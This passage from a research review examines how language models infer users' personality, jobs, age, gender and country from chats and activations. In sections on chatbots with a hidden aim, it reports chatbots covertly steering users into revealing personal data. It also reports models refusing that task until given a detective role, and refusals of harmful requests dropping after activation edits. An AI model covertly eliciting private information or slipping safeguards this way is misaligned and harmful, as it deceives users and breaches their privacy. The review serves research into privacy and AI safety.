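A score that agrees with a questionnaire isn't necessarily useful for anything else. Fan and colleagues collected 407 students' grades and their peers' ratings of how well the students had adjusted to college. The predicted scores were only weakly related to these outcomes, although in some analyses adding them to the questionnaire scores improved prediction. *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* found similar results among 159 job candidates and other professionals from Serbia and Montenegro. Their chatbot scores were less affected than questionnaire scores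 by people presenting themselves in a good light, but didn't significantly predict real-world outcomes. The chatbot scores agreed well with conventional tests only for some traits, mainly extraversion and conscientiousness.

A newer study, *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), used prompted models for the whole process. Gemini 2.5 Flash held 20 short conversations with each participant, four for each trait. One opened with the question of whether the person would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. Each conversation ended once the model determined that it had enough information, or after ten messages from the user. A separate model then read all 20 transcripts and scored the person.

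The correlations with a 50-item questionnaire ranged from .38 for agreeableness to .58 for extraversion, close to the assessor's results. The researchers had hoped for 100 participants but got 33, and with so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the agreeableness correlation runs from about .04 to .64.

Matšenas and colleagues call three of the traits statistically equivalent between the two methods because the average scores didn't differ significantly. That is weak evidence in a sample this small, and two methods can have the same average while ranking people quite differently. Participants rated both profiles about equally accurate, at 4 out of 5. But the profiles agreed only moderately, so some people must have accepted two rather different descriptions of themselves, and we can't learn much about accuracy from their ratings.

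Typing may also limit what an interview reveals. Sylvara, Wang and colleagues, in *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, had a chatbot ask 130 students and 88 working adults 15 questions about how they had behaved at work. The typed answers averaged 48 words, compared with 166 in an earlier study in Switzerland where people answered similar questions aloud to human interviewers. The chatbot also never followed up on answers, and if someone asked what a question meant, it repeated the question.

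Three people and a prompted model, Llama 3.1, rated the typed answers. The model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at .68 for students and about .73 for workers, but the human ratings correlated with the interviewees' self-ratings at only .23 and .17 on average. So the model was a good substitute for the human raters, who weren't very good at matching how the interviewees saw themselves.

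A long interview with tailored follow-up questions doesn't guarantee accurate personality judgments. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a model interview 46 adults for about an hour each, with ten open questions and then three to five follow-ups that depended on the answers. GPT-5 read the transcripts and rated each person high or low on each Big Five trait. It was right 60.4% of the time without the follow-ups and 61.7% with them. The cutoff between high and low was a fixed score rather than the average, so always guessing the more common rating might well be right more than 50% of the time.

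The follow-ups helped GPT-5 name people's Myers-Briggs types. The share of people whose type was among its two guesses rose from 32.6% to 54.3%, a net gain of ten people.

Su and colleagues also asked the participants what they would do in 25 dilemmas involving issues such as fairness, money or loyalty. GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of the answers correctly when given the full interview and 39.2% when given no information about the person. Choosing the most popular answer among the other participants was correct 40.7% of the time. An hour of talking about oneself apparently reveals little about what one would do in these dilemmas.

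### Chatbots with a hidden aim

In the experiment by Peters and colleagues, the chatbot assessed people's personalities without disclosing that purpose. A chatbot could use the same method to find out where someone lives. The researchers who tested GPT-4 on Reddit profiles in 2023 thought that trying this on real people would raise serious ethical concerns, so they used GPT-4 to simulate both the chatbot and the user.

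One copy posed as an engaging companion, with a hidden instruction to work out the user's location, age and sex. Before each message, it wrote a private note on what it knew so far and why its next message would help. The other copy played a user with an invented profile and had instructions not to reveal any of the three facts. Across 224 conversations, the first copy's best guess was right 59.2% of the time overall: 60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex. A random guess of the user's sex would be right about half the time.

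The conversations involved only 20 invented users, so they provide much less evidence than conversations with 224 different people would. GPT-4 also played both sides. When it plays a 45-year-old man from Cape Town, it writes what it associates with such men, and the copy guessing his traits has the same associations. Some real users would get bored and leave, notice the odd questions, or lie, while others would state their age early on. The simulation shows that GPT-4 can steer a conversation towards a hidden goal, but not how often this would work on people.

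Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 participants to chatbots built on three open models, and told them the experiment's full purpose afterwards. Some participants got an ordinary chatbot. The others got one instructed to collect personal information in one of three styles. The direct version simply asked for it, and the helpful version dealt with the user's request first. The sympathetic version also offered emotional support, told short stories about other people and promised confidentiality.

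The models refused when the researchers simply told them to ask for personal data, but complied when given a role such as investigator or detective.

More than 90% of the people who talked to a data-collecting chatbot disclosed something personal, compared with 24% of a separate group who could fill in an optional form in return for a more personalised chat. The direct and helpful versions of the chatbot collected the most personal information. The sympathetic version collected less, but people trusted it as much as the ordinary chatbot.

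People also lied less to the sympathetic version. The researchers could check some answers against participants' Prolific records, and in a sample of people who had admitted faking, they confirmed that 40 had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct or helpful version, four to the sympathetic one and three to the ordinary chatbot. The chatbots that collected the most information therefore probably also collected the most false information.

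### Occupation in conversation

Job title was among the six kinds of information that participants in Zhan and colleagues' experiment disclosed most often. This suggests that a company can learn what many of its users do for a living by having a chatbot ask them. But the experiment counted disclosures, so it doesn't show how well a model would guess the jobs of people who never mention them.

Researchers still need to run a version of the three-instruction experiment for occupation, using real people whose jobs they know but who don't state those jobs in the chat. The closest work with interview chatbots is probably *Predicting Vocational Interests through an AI-based Chatbot* (Li, 2023), which tried to measure what kinds of work appeal to people. Interests are a poor guide to a person's actual job, since many people would rather be doing different work.

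A recent simulation does include occupation, along with 23 other attributes such as income and disability. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) studied assistants with memory, a feature that stores notes about a user and uses them in later conversations. The assistants had no instructions to find out anything about users. Claude Sonnet 5 played 300 users whose attributes came from real census survey records, and each simulated user brought an assistant 80 requests for help over 80 sessions.

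In every run, the assistant wrote a summary after each session, but only half the setups let it read those summaries while talking. By the later sessions, a model correctly inferred more attributes from the records of assistants that could read their summaries, and the gap generally grew. In early sessions, it sometimes inferred fewer from those records, because users who didn't have to repeat themselves wrote less.

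The gap grew because the assistants kept bringing up what they had stored. In one example, a user mentions changing shifts. In a later session, the assistant assumes the user works shifts, and the user accepts this and adds a new detail, which ends up in the next summary. With memory, 38% of the assistants' responses carried something forward from an earlier session. After the opening message of a session, users stated an attribute outright in 18.5% of their messages with memory and 12.1% without it.

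To check that these reminders caused the extra disclosures, Kaneko and colleagues removed them from the responses. Over ten sessions, the number of newly inferred attributes fell from 96 to 58 per thousand.

These users were language models, which may confirm a guess more readily than people would. The main measure also averages all 24 attributes, so it doesn't single out occupation. The researchers did run a small pilot with eight people, whom they told not to state any of the attributes. The assistant alternated between using its memory and ignoring it. For all eight participants, more attributes first became inferable while the assistant was using its memory than while it was ignoring it.

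## What donated ChatGPT histories reveal

ChatGPT users can download their chat histories, and some have donated them to researchers and filled in a survey. The histories cover months of real use, and the survey answers serve as ground truth. Two studies from 2026 used such histories. One trained a classifier to predict users' personality, and the other prompted a model to guess their country, gender and age. Neither measured how well a prompted model infers a user's job or personality.

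### Personality from 62,090 chats

For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users in the United States and the United Kingdom, about 93 per person. The users also took a standard Big Five personality test.

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on the chats to sort people into three levels on each trait. Despite the paper's title, they didn't ask a chatbot to judge anyone's personality. Results from a trained classifier like this show that chats contain information about personality, but not how much of it ChatGPT would detect if asked.

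The classifier beat random guessing for some combinations of trait and type of conversation. For extraversion, in chats about relationships and personal reflection, its accuracy was 44% above the baseline. That is a relative gain:

accuracy = 1.44 × baseline

With three levels, random guessing is right a third of the time, and always naming the most common level is right at least that often. If the baseline was 33.3%, the classifier's accuracy was 48%, a gain of 14.7 percentage points. The Euronews article *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the classifier's best accuracy was 61%, so the baseline was at most 42.4% and the gain at most 18.6 points. The classifier therefore chose the wrong level between 39% and 52% of the time.

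If the three levels were equal thirds of a normal distribution, 48% accuracy would correspond to a correlation of about .47. This would beat the best Facebook model, which reached .42 for extraversion after training on a hundred times as many people. Some of that advantage may be real, since people who discuss their relationships often describe how they behave around others, which is what an extraversion questionnaire asks about. But the study covered five traits and several types of conversation, and the highest of many noisy results is usually too high. The sample is also small. If the test set was a fifth of the users, or about 134 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would be about .2 to .65.

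Press reports disagree on which traits were easiest to predict. Desmarais names agreeableness and emotional stability, and says the model struggled with conscientiousness. RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) names extraversion and neuroticism, and says chats about religion were informative about conscientiousness. Both rankings could be right if one is based on accuracy and the other on improvement over the baseline, since the baseline may differ between traits.

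### Country, gender and age from cleaned histories

Companies and researchers often remove names and explicit personal statements from chat logs before sharing them. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested how well this hides who the users are. In February 2026 they collected complete ChatGPT histories through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks. Of the 1,057 users in the main test, 456 were in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan.

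Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, first read the messages and flagged any in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. A message beginning "As a single mother" had to be removed, but "How do I pay my loan?" could stay. The same model then read each user's remaining messages, wrote two or three sentences of reasoning and made a guess. It chose gender and age bracket from a list, but could name any country.

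The table gives weighted F1, which is the average of the classes' F1 scores weighted by class size. The trained classifier used word counts, topics and measures of style.

| Attribute | Always the most common answer | Trained classifier | Prompted Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | .26 | .52 | .86 |
| Gender | .52 | .64 | .76 |
| Age bracket | .23 | .48 | .51 |

The result for country is impressive, although Brazil was easy to identify because Brazilians mostly write in Portuguese. A program that answered "Brazil" for Portuguese and "India" for everything else would score about .49, so the trained classifier seems to have learned little beyond this rule. Llama, by contrast, got the country right for 81% of users in India, Nigeria and Pakistan, where always answering "India" would be right for 54%.

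It's less clear how much of this was inference. Zaman and Garimella say in their introduction that they removed place names when cleaning the data, but in their methods section they describe detecting names only to count disclosures. If place names stayed in, a user who asked about buses in Lahore had practically stated their country. The filter's instructions also don't cover phrases like "my husband", which may have helped identify users' gender.

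The same model filtered the messages and made the guesses, so that the guesses would not draw on information unavailable to the filter. But the model filtered messages one at a time, and could combine hundreds of them when guessing. A question about an entrance exam, a price in rupees and a complaint about a power cut might each pass the filter but together point to one country.

Llama was barely better than the trained classifier at inferring age. It put 52% of users in the correct age bracket out of four, while always answering "25–34" would have been right for 40%.

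### How much history the guesses needed

Zaman and Garimella repeated every guess with the first 5% of a user's messages, then the first 10%, and so on up to the full history. The table shows accuracy at some of these points.

| Attribute | Most common answer | First 5% | First 25% | First 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 43.1% | 58.6% | 75.1% | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Gender | 65.9% | 72.8% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 76.1% |
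| Age bracket | 40.1% | 43.4% | 48.7% | 51.9% | 52.0% |

The researchers conclude that the first 5% already contains most of the information about country and gender. This is fair for gender. For country, it holds for weighted F1, which was .70 at that point, but accuracy rose another 22 points as the model read more. F1 looks better early because many wrong guesses named countries outside the study, which doesn't lower the precision for the four countries in it.

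Before cleaning, the donors had written an average of roughly 1,100 messages each, so 5% is around 50 messages for an average history and one message for a history of 20.

Zaman and Garimella also measured how much of a user's history the model needed before its guess became and stayed correct. The median was 5% for country and gender, and 70% for age. These figures exclude users the model never guessed correctly, and they partly reflect its default answers. A model that guesses "male" before reading any messages is right about every man from the start, which may be why this model needed an average of 21% of the history for men and 37% for women.

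More text didn't always help. The model recognised 94% of Brazilians from the first quarter of their messages, but only 81% from all their messages. Its accuracy on age fell from 52% to 43% when it read 65% of the history instead of 60%, then recovered at 70%. The users were the same throughout, so a single guess from a long log can depend a good deal on where the log stops.

### Who the model got wrong

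Llama labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the correct age bracket. It also failed to identify the country of 51 Nigerians (about a quarter of them) and 89 Pakistanis (about half).

Zaman and Garimella write that the model mistook these Nigerians and Pakistanis for Americans or Britons. That can't be true of all 140, because the model named the United States or the United Kingdom only 113 times in the whole study. It also labelled about 60 people from other countries as Indian, probably including some of these Pakistanis.

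The researchers read 600 of the model's explanations, 200 for each attribute, and found four recurring assumptions:

- Programming, Linux, cybersecurity and finance suggested a man.
- Advanced technical skill suggested someone in the United States or Britain.
- Fluent English without local slang or currency suggested an American.
- Modern software and current interests suggested someone young, so users over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software ended up in a younger bracket.

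The errors fit these explanations, but that doesn't prove the assumptions caused them. Harbison and Goel found that a model's stated reasons can be poor guides to what its predictions depend on. A better test would be to remove the technical messages from the histories of women the model misclassified as men and see whether its answers changed.

Guessing "male" for every Linux user can raise overall accuracy, but it misclassifies every woman who uses Linux. Similarly, a model that correctly infers that a woman is a network engineer may get her gender wrong as a result. The biography classifiers in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study had the same problem in reverse, because they used signs of gender to guess occupation.

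The sample probably made some of these results worse and others better. Clickworker users tend to be younger, better with technology and more fluent in English than most people in their countries. Their youth and technical skill make technical women and technical 50-year-olds more common in the sample than elsewhere, while their fluent English may have helped Llama understand their messages.

### Search and video histories from the same people

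For 212 of the Indian users, Zaman and Garimella also had Google search, YouTube search and YouTube watch histories. Llama made the same kinds of guesses from each source. The figures are weighted F1 scores.

| Attribute | ChatGPT | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube videos watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | .54 | .44 | .49 | .39 |
| Gender | .88 | .90 | .89 | .86 |
| Religion | .71 | .75 | .83 | .72 |
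| Education | .78 | .73 | .68 | .67 |
| Monthly income | .56 | .62 | .55 | .51 |
| Vote in the 2024 election | .52 | .46 | .43 | .29 |

ChatGPT histories were about as revealing as search histories. Differences of a few hundredths amount to a handful of people, so the order within most rows could easily change in another sample. The gender scores are also less impressive than they look, because 174 of the 212 people were men, so always answering "male" would score .74.

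YouTube searches probably had the advantage for religion because people search for particular prayers and rituals, often in a particular language, and a single such search can reveal a person's religion. ChatGPT histories gave the best result for education, the attribute here closest to occupation. But education had only three levels, with everyone from "graduate" upwards in one group. If most of these online workers have degrees, a program that labelled everyone a graduate would also do well.

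Llama couldn't identify any of the 18 users aged 45 or over from any of the four sources. Since their searches and videos didn't help either, the problem probably lies more in how the model represents older people than in what they type to ChatGPT.

### The closest tests of jobs and personality

The most direct test of whether a prompted model can infer personality is *ChatGPT 4 and personality prediction*, a conference poster by Eslami, Cheetham and Valizadeh. Its 36 participants used ChatGPT for 12 weeks and filled in a Persian version of the BFI-10, a ten-question Big Five test. The researchers then told GPT-4 to act as a psychologist and score the participants from what they had typed.

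| Trait | Correlation with self-ratings |
|---|---|
| Neuroticism | .40 |
| Openness | .20 |
| Agreeableness | .17 |
| Conscientiousness | .14 |
| Extraversion | .03 |

The average correlation is .19, between the .12 that Peters and colleagues got from one short conversation with a plain assistant and the .31 that GPT-4 reached on Facebook posts in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*. An average of .19 is plausible for ordinary chat logs, but 36 people are too few to establish it. Only the correlation for neuroticism was significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about .08 to .64.

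Eslami and colleagues also report that GPT-4 rated low scorers too high and high scorers too low. This pattern is normal for weak predictions, because a model that can't tell people apart gives most of them a middling score.

A much larger study, *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), measured symptoms of depression, which are closely related to neuroticism. The researchers collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada, who also answered the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about depressive symptoms over the past two weeks. About a quarter (195) scored 10 or more, the threshold for moderate symptoms.

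The best classifier used LIWC word categories from the users' own messages. Given one person above the depression threshold and one below, it rated the first as more likely to be depressed 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If scores are normally distributed, this corresponds to a correlation of about .19 with symptom severity. Of the people it flagged, 34% were above the threshold, compared with 25% of all participants. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the classifier is too weak for screening.

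This was also a trained classifier based on word counts, and a prompted model that understands whole sentences might do better. However, the conversations went back well beyond the two weeks that the questionnaire covered, and an old message about a bad winter is weak evidence of how someone felt during those two weeks. This mismatch should matter less when inferring a stable trait such as neuroticism.

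There seems to be no comparable test for occupation. Public chat collections can't provide one because they lack correct answers to check inferences against. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) explains that WildChat, a set of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, includes locations and scrambled IP addresses. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which is about the same size, has even less information about its users. Neither has questionnaires or job titles. A family or office can also share one address, so a "user" in WildChat may be several people.

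Researchers can still infer profiles from these collections, but they can't check whether the profiles match the users. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) builds personality-style profiles from both collections and warns against treating them as reliable descriptions of any individual.

The next best check is to ask other people whether the evidence supports a guess. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to list lasting facts about WildChat users, such as "an artist or illustrator" or "a parent or guardian". Annotators then accepted each one, rejected it, or marked it uncertain. They had more doubts about guesses from these real conversations than about guesses from artificial ones, and judged an additional 22% problematic.

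GPT-5.4 sorted the 1,225 doubtful guesses by what was wrong with them. In 54% of cases, Llama had overgeneralized, for example by inferring "is learning French" from a single translation request. In 20%, the evidence was missing. In 16%, Llama had attributed details of the task to the user, such as five years of marketing experience that came from a fictional cover letter.

Newer models were not much better at spotting these mistakes. Given the same instructions as the annotators, GPT-5.4 caught 48% of the unsupported guesses. A prompt that described the common errors raised this to 97%, but GPT-5.4 then flagged about three quarters of all guesses, although only about a third were unsupported. The annotators agreed with one another only modestly, so part of the problem is that people differ on how much evidence is enough.

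A model may not need to infer much about users' occupations. Llama labeled 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages in Zaman and Garimella's full collection, before cleaning, as containing personal information. Job and education was the largest of twenty categories, accounting for a quarter of these messages, or 8.7% of all messages. Statements of age made up about 0.5% of all messages and statements of gender about 0.1%.

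The count is on the high side because Llama was instructed to assume that whatever users ask about concerns them, and it also includes students describing their courses. Still, the average donor would have around 90 messages about work or study, and one plain statement is enough to reveal a job. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a set of artificial conversations for testing assistants, assumes that users rarely say who they are, which fits age and gender much better than work.

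To measure how well occupation can be inferred, researchers would first have to remove statements in which users reveal their jobs. Zaman and Garimella's filter wouldn't be enough, because its rules don't mention jobs and "I teach chemistry" could pass.

### Chat logs and posts as evidence about a person

Most accuracy figures for personality and occupation come from social media posts. Chat logs differ from posts in ways that should make occupation easier to infer but have mixed effects on how easy personality is to infer. The table lists the expected effects.

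| In chat logs | Occupation | Personality |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with tasks | Easier, if the tasks come from the user's own job | Harder, because the task determines much of the wording |
| Work documents | Much easier | Little help |
| Text by other people, or fiction | Harder | Harder |
| Private confidences | Slightly easier | Easier, especially for neuroticism |
| Great length | Easier | Easier up to a point |

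A nurse might never post about medication charts, since her friends don't want to read about them and her employer might object, but she has good reason to ask an assistant about them every week. Regular use for work should therefore identify jobs that hardly show on Twitter, such as banking, where the blog classifier did badly. But people also ask for help with things they don't know how to do. A plumber who needs a contract may ask more legal questions than a lawyer, and an application letter describes the job somebody wants. How often people ask and how difficult their questions are should help to separate these cases, since a lawyer is unlikely to ask what a contract is.

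Much of the text in donated ChatGPT histories is of little use for inferring personality, because introverts and extraverts word requests to fix a formula or shorten a report in much the same way.

Pasted text makes it harder to infer a user's personality from word counts. Suppose someone writes 100 messages of 20 words each and pastes a 500-word document into 20 of them. Her own words make up 2,000 of the 12,000 total, or 17%, so a program that counts words would mostly measure the personality of whoever wrote the documents. A prompted model can often distinguish a pasted email from the request above it, but it needs instructions to do so. The instructions for extracting facts about users in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) exclude quotations, biblical passages, fictional characters and role-play commands such as "You are a code analyst". Such a rule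 would also have to handle documents that users wrote themselves, which are good evidence of their jobs.

Private conversations should give chat logs an advantage over social media posts. People have less reason to look cheerful when nobody else is reading, and they tell ChatGPT things they wouldn't put on Facebook. Sehgal and colleagues found that these conversations are informative but rare. Their figures are averages per person.

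| Share of conversations | Below the depression threshold | At or above it |
|---|---|---|
| About mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| About problems with other people | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| About loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| With sustained self-blame or hopelessness | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% |

Conversations about loneliness made up nearly three times the share of chats among people with more symptoms, but still only about one in 45. Someone who uses ChatGPT only at work may have none, so the absence of distress in their log is almost no evidence about their symptoms. The rarity of these conversations would help explain why large group differences led to such weak predictions for individuals. It also fits the result for extraversion in chats about relationships. A company that wanted to profile its users' personalities would probably get better results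 by selecting the few relevant conversations than by analyzing all of them.

Late-night use also needs careful interpretation, because it might reflect insomnia, loneliness, a new baby or night shifts. A model could easily misclassify a nurse's working hours as a sign of depression.

Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT's replies alone carried some information about users' symptoms, since ChatGPT answers a worried person differently from someone who wants a recipe. Removing the user's messages from a log therefore wouldn't remove all the evidence about the user.

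Finally, the logs are long, averaging 244 conversations per person in Sehgal and colleagues' data. Desmarais reports that the Zurich classifier also did best with longer histories. A longer log helps identify a person's job mainly by raising the chance that a decisive clue turns up. After that, the rest of the log can only confirm the clue or add a complication such as a career change. For personality, a first conversation about a quarrel with a sister may add much more than another hundred requests to debug code.

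## What an assistant infers when nobody asks it to

In most of the tests so far, somebody asked the model for a guess, which ordinary users rarely do. In *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) call it "implicit personalization" when a model infers a user's background from cues and tailors its answer accordingly. For example, a user mentions the Eiffel Tower, later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, and gets the rate for the euro.

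People who say that assistants make such inferences unprompted can mean three things. Suppose a user asks how far apart to give two blood pressure tablets to "my lady in bed 6". The model's internal state might represent the user as a nurse. That information might change the answer, for instance by removing the advice to ask a doctor. Or the assistant might state the inference, as in "As a nurse, you'll know that...". A model can represent the user's occupation without using it in the answer, and can use it without mentioning it, so each of the three needs its own test.

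| Claim | How to test it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The internal state carries information about the user | Try to read the attribute from the model's internal numbers | Whether the model uses the information |
| The information changes the answers | Keep the question the same, change the cue or the internal numbers, and compare answers | Whether the model drew a conclusion about the person or just continued the topic |
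| The model states the inference unasked | Search its answers, reasoning and saved notes | Inferences that it never puts into words |

### Reading attributes from activations

As a language model reads, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word by a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small trained classifier that reads these numbers instead of the text. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built probes for LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta with 5,120 numbers in each list. They worked in five steps:

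1. They needed conversations by users with known attributes and found no suitable collection, so they had two language models write 13,900 of them. Each imaginary user had an assigned age group, gender, education level or socioeconomic status.
2. They gave each conversation to LLaMa2Chat, added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or another attribute), and recorded the activations at the last word.
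3. They fitted one probe per category, such as "child" against all other ages, on 80% of the conversations.
4. They tested the probes on the other 20%.
5. They altered the activations while the model was answering questions and checked whether the answers changed.

The probe gives every activation a weight and turns the total into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−sum of weight × activation))

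If three activations are 2, −1 and 0.5 and their weights are 1, 0.5 and −2, the weighted sum is 0.5 and the probability is 62%. The weights also give a direction in which to push the activations. Moving these three by one unit in that direction raises the sum to about 2.8 and the probability to 94%.

The sentence added in step 2 is practically a request for the inference. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the activations at the end of the user's last message, with nothing added. These probes are better evidence of unprompted inference, and they were almost as accurate as the first set.

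| Attribute | Categories | Accuracy with the added sentence | Accuracy without it | Answers changed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| Gender | 2 | 94% | 91% | 93% |
| Education | 3 | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 3 | 97% | 95% | 97% |

For the last column, the researchers used the second set of probes to push the model towards opposite groups, such as male and female, and had it answer the same question each time. They then asked GPT-4 to match the two answers to the two groups, a task where guessing would be right half the time. They used only 30 questions per attribute and picked ones whose answers might depend on that attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event.

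Some changes were more serious. When asked how to get to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

The accuracies are far higher than any in the previous sections, but the conversations were easy to classify. The models that wrote them were told to make sure each conversation reflected the user's attribute, so the conversations were full of clues. Real users who want a formula fixed don't deliberately signal their age.

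### Two objections to probes

One objection is that a probe may only be picking up what the words already give away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

share of the gap recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a probe is right 97% of the time and the ceiling is 100%. If simple features reach 60%, the probe recovers about 93% of the gap between them and the ceiling. If they reach 95%, it recovers only 40%, so 97% is much less impressive.

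Garg revisited four probing studies, one of them about users' demographics, and compared their results with a baseline computed from the text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that LLaMa2Chat builds a model of its users. Chen and colleagues reported that accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, which suggested to them that the probes weren't just reading the raw text. But deeper layers might only make the same clues easier for a probe to read.

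The other objection is that a model may hold information it never uses. A model has to keep track of the conversation to reply, so a probe might find traces of "night shift" in its activations even if they don't affect the recipe it writes. Researchers have even trained accurate probes on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

Altering the activations answers part of this second objection. If the model stops suggesting direct flights when its activations are pushed towards "low status", it can evidently use that direction. But an artificially strong push doesn't show that the model was using the information in the original conversation. To show that, researchers need to find an effect that occurs without a push, remove the information, and see whether the effect goes away.

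### What the model takes the user to be

A model can also be wrong about its user. If it treats a female engineer as a man, a probe trained to predict her true gender is trained on the wrong label for what the model inferred. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore measured what they call revealed beliefs in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a study from the research group Transluce. They continued the conversation with a question whose answer depends on the attribute, such as where to renew a driver's licence, and had another model judge what the answer assumed about the user.

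They then trained copies of two Llama 3.1 models, which they call decoders, to answer questions about the activations in plain language, such as what nationality the model assigns to the user. The training data covered dozens of attributes, and unlike probes, the decoders could also answer questions about attributes outside that data.

The most realistic test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose users had filled in a survey. For the smaller Llama, the decoder's output matched the user's stated gender 61% of the time and the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. When asked directly, the model gave the user's stated gender 56% of the time. If about half the users were women, guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so the model's internal estimate of a user's gender was poor after one conversation. The researchers had also excluded conversations where the model's revealed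 belief was inconsistent.

Revealed beliefs are hard to measure because the follow-up question can create the belief. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. They found two follow-ups that worked for gender in the smaller model, an imaginary Wikipedia biography box and an imaginary obituary, but none that worked for other attributes or for the larger model.

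The researchers tested occupation only on artificial self-descriptions, with 62 possible jobs. The model had to write a biography box for the user, in which they had already begun the occupation line. Across occupation, country, religion and gender, the smaller Llama filled in the intended value for about two thirds of 4,000 descriptions. That is decent for stereotyped descriptions, but a line that begins "occupation =" forces a guess, much like a direct question, so the result shows only what the model can infer when required to.

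In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a different method, which needs no information about the real users. They took about 27,000 conversations from WildChat and 31,000 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For each one, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. They compressed the model's activations at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers and gave these to a second copy of the model, along with the questions but not the conversation. Training adjusted the compression until the second copy gave roughly the same answers as the first, so the 128 numbers had to contain what the model had inferred about the user.

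The researchers could then edit those beliefs. When they pushed Llama-3.1-8B from one belief to another, such as from "male" to "female", 78% of its multiple-choice answers switched. Pushing the ordinary activations switched 21%, and a random push of the same size switched 13%. The comparison is biased towards the new method, which was trained to reproduce exactly this kind of answer. The edits were also imprecise, switching 37% of the answers about other attributes.

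Refusals are a better test because they don't involve questions about the user. Llama refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, but only 62% after Holmov and colleagues shifted its belief about the user's intent from hostile to benign. Shifting its belief about the user's gender had about as little effect as a random shift.

Their results also cast doubt on studies that use artificial conversations. A probe trained on messages in which users state an attribute or give a stereotyped cue scored an F1 of .99 on similar messages but only .43 on real conversations. Part of the drop may come from a change in scoring, because on real conversations an answer counted as correct if it matched the model's choice in the multiple-choice test. But probes trained on the model's beliefs about real conversations scored .70 by the same standard, so the artificial training data probably caused much of the drop.

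Some of an assistant's apparent inferences about a user may be defaults that were there before the user revealed anything. The average user in these models' internal representations was male, European, middle-income and apolitical, although confidence was high only that he meant no harm. A model may represent a woman who asks for a pasta recipe as male because nothing has shifted it from that default.

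### Answers that shift with implied identity

Researchers can also study a model's behavior without examining its internals. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied both, using 14,000 simulated conversations and three open models. The simulated user said hello, sometimes stating their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, and then asked for six pieces of advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some topics were neutral, such as bread, and others fitted a stereotype, such as beer for men.

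All three models inferred users' groups, especially gender and race, from the stereotypes. For some groups they did this even when the user had said otherwise, and all three did so for gender. For example, a model could represent a user as a woman after he said he was a man and then talked about designing clothes.

Even with neutral topics, some models did not always retain what the user had told them. After six rounds with Gemma, the user's stated gender was still the most likely completion of "the gender of this user is" in only 69% of conversations. For stated socioeconomic status, the figure was at least 99% in all three models.

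To see whether these inferences affected answers, Neplenbroek and colleagues asked questions such as which books or films represent "people from my background". Such questions come close to asking the assistant to infer the user's background. A request for film recommendations is a better test because the assistant can answer it well without knowing who is asking.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, used that request. They had GPT-4o write pairs of conversations with the same overall topics, one with cues such as a mention of Kwanzaa and one without. Neither conversation stated the user's race, gender or age, and both ended by asking for five films. They tested five models on 50 pairs for each of nine groups.

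The recommendations shifted significantly in 31 of the 45 combinations of model and group. Cues for a Black user or a child changed the films that all five models recommended, while cues for a white user changed the recommendations of none. One possible reason is that the models' default recommendations already fit their assumptions about white users.

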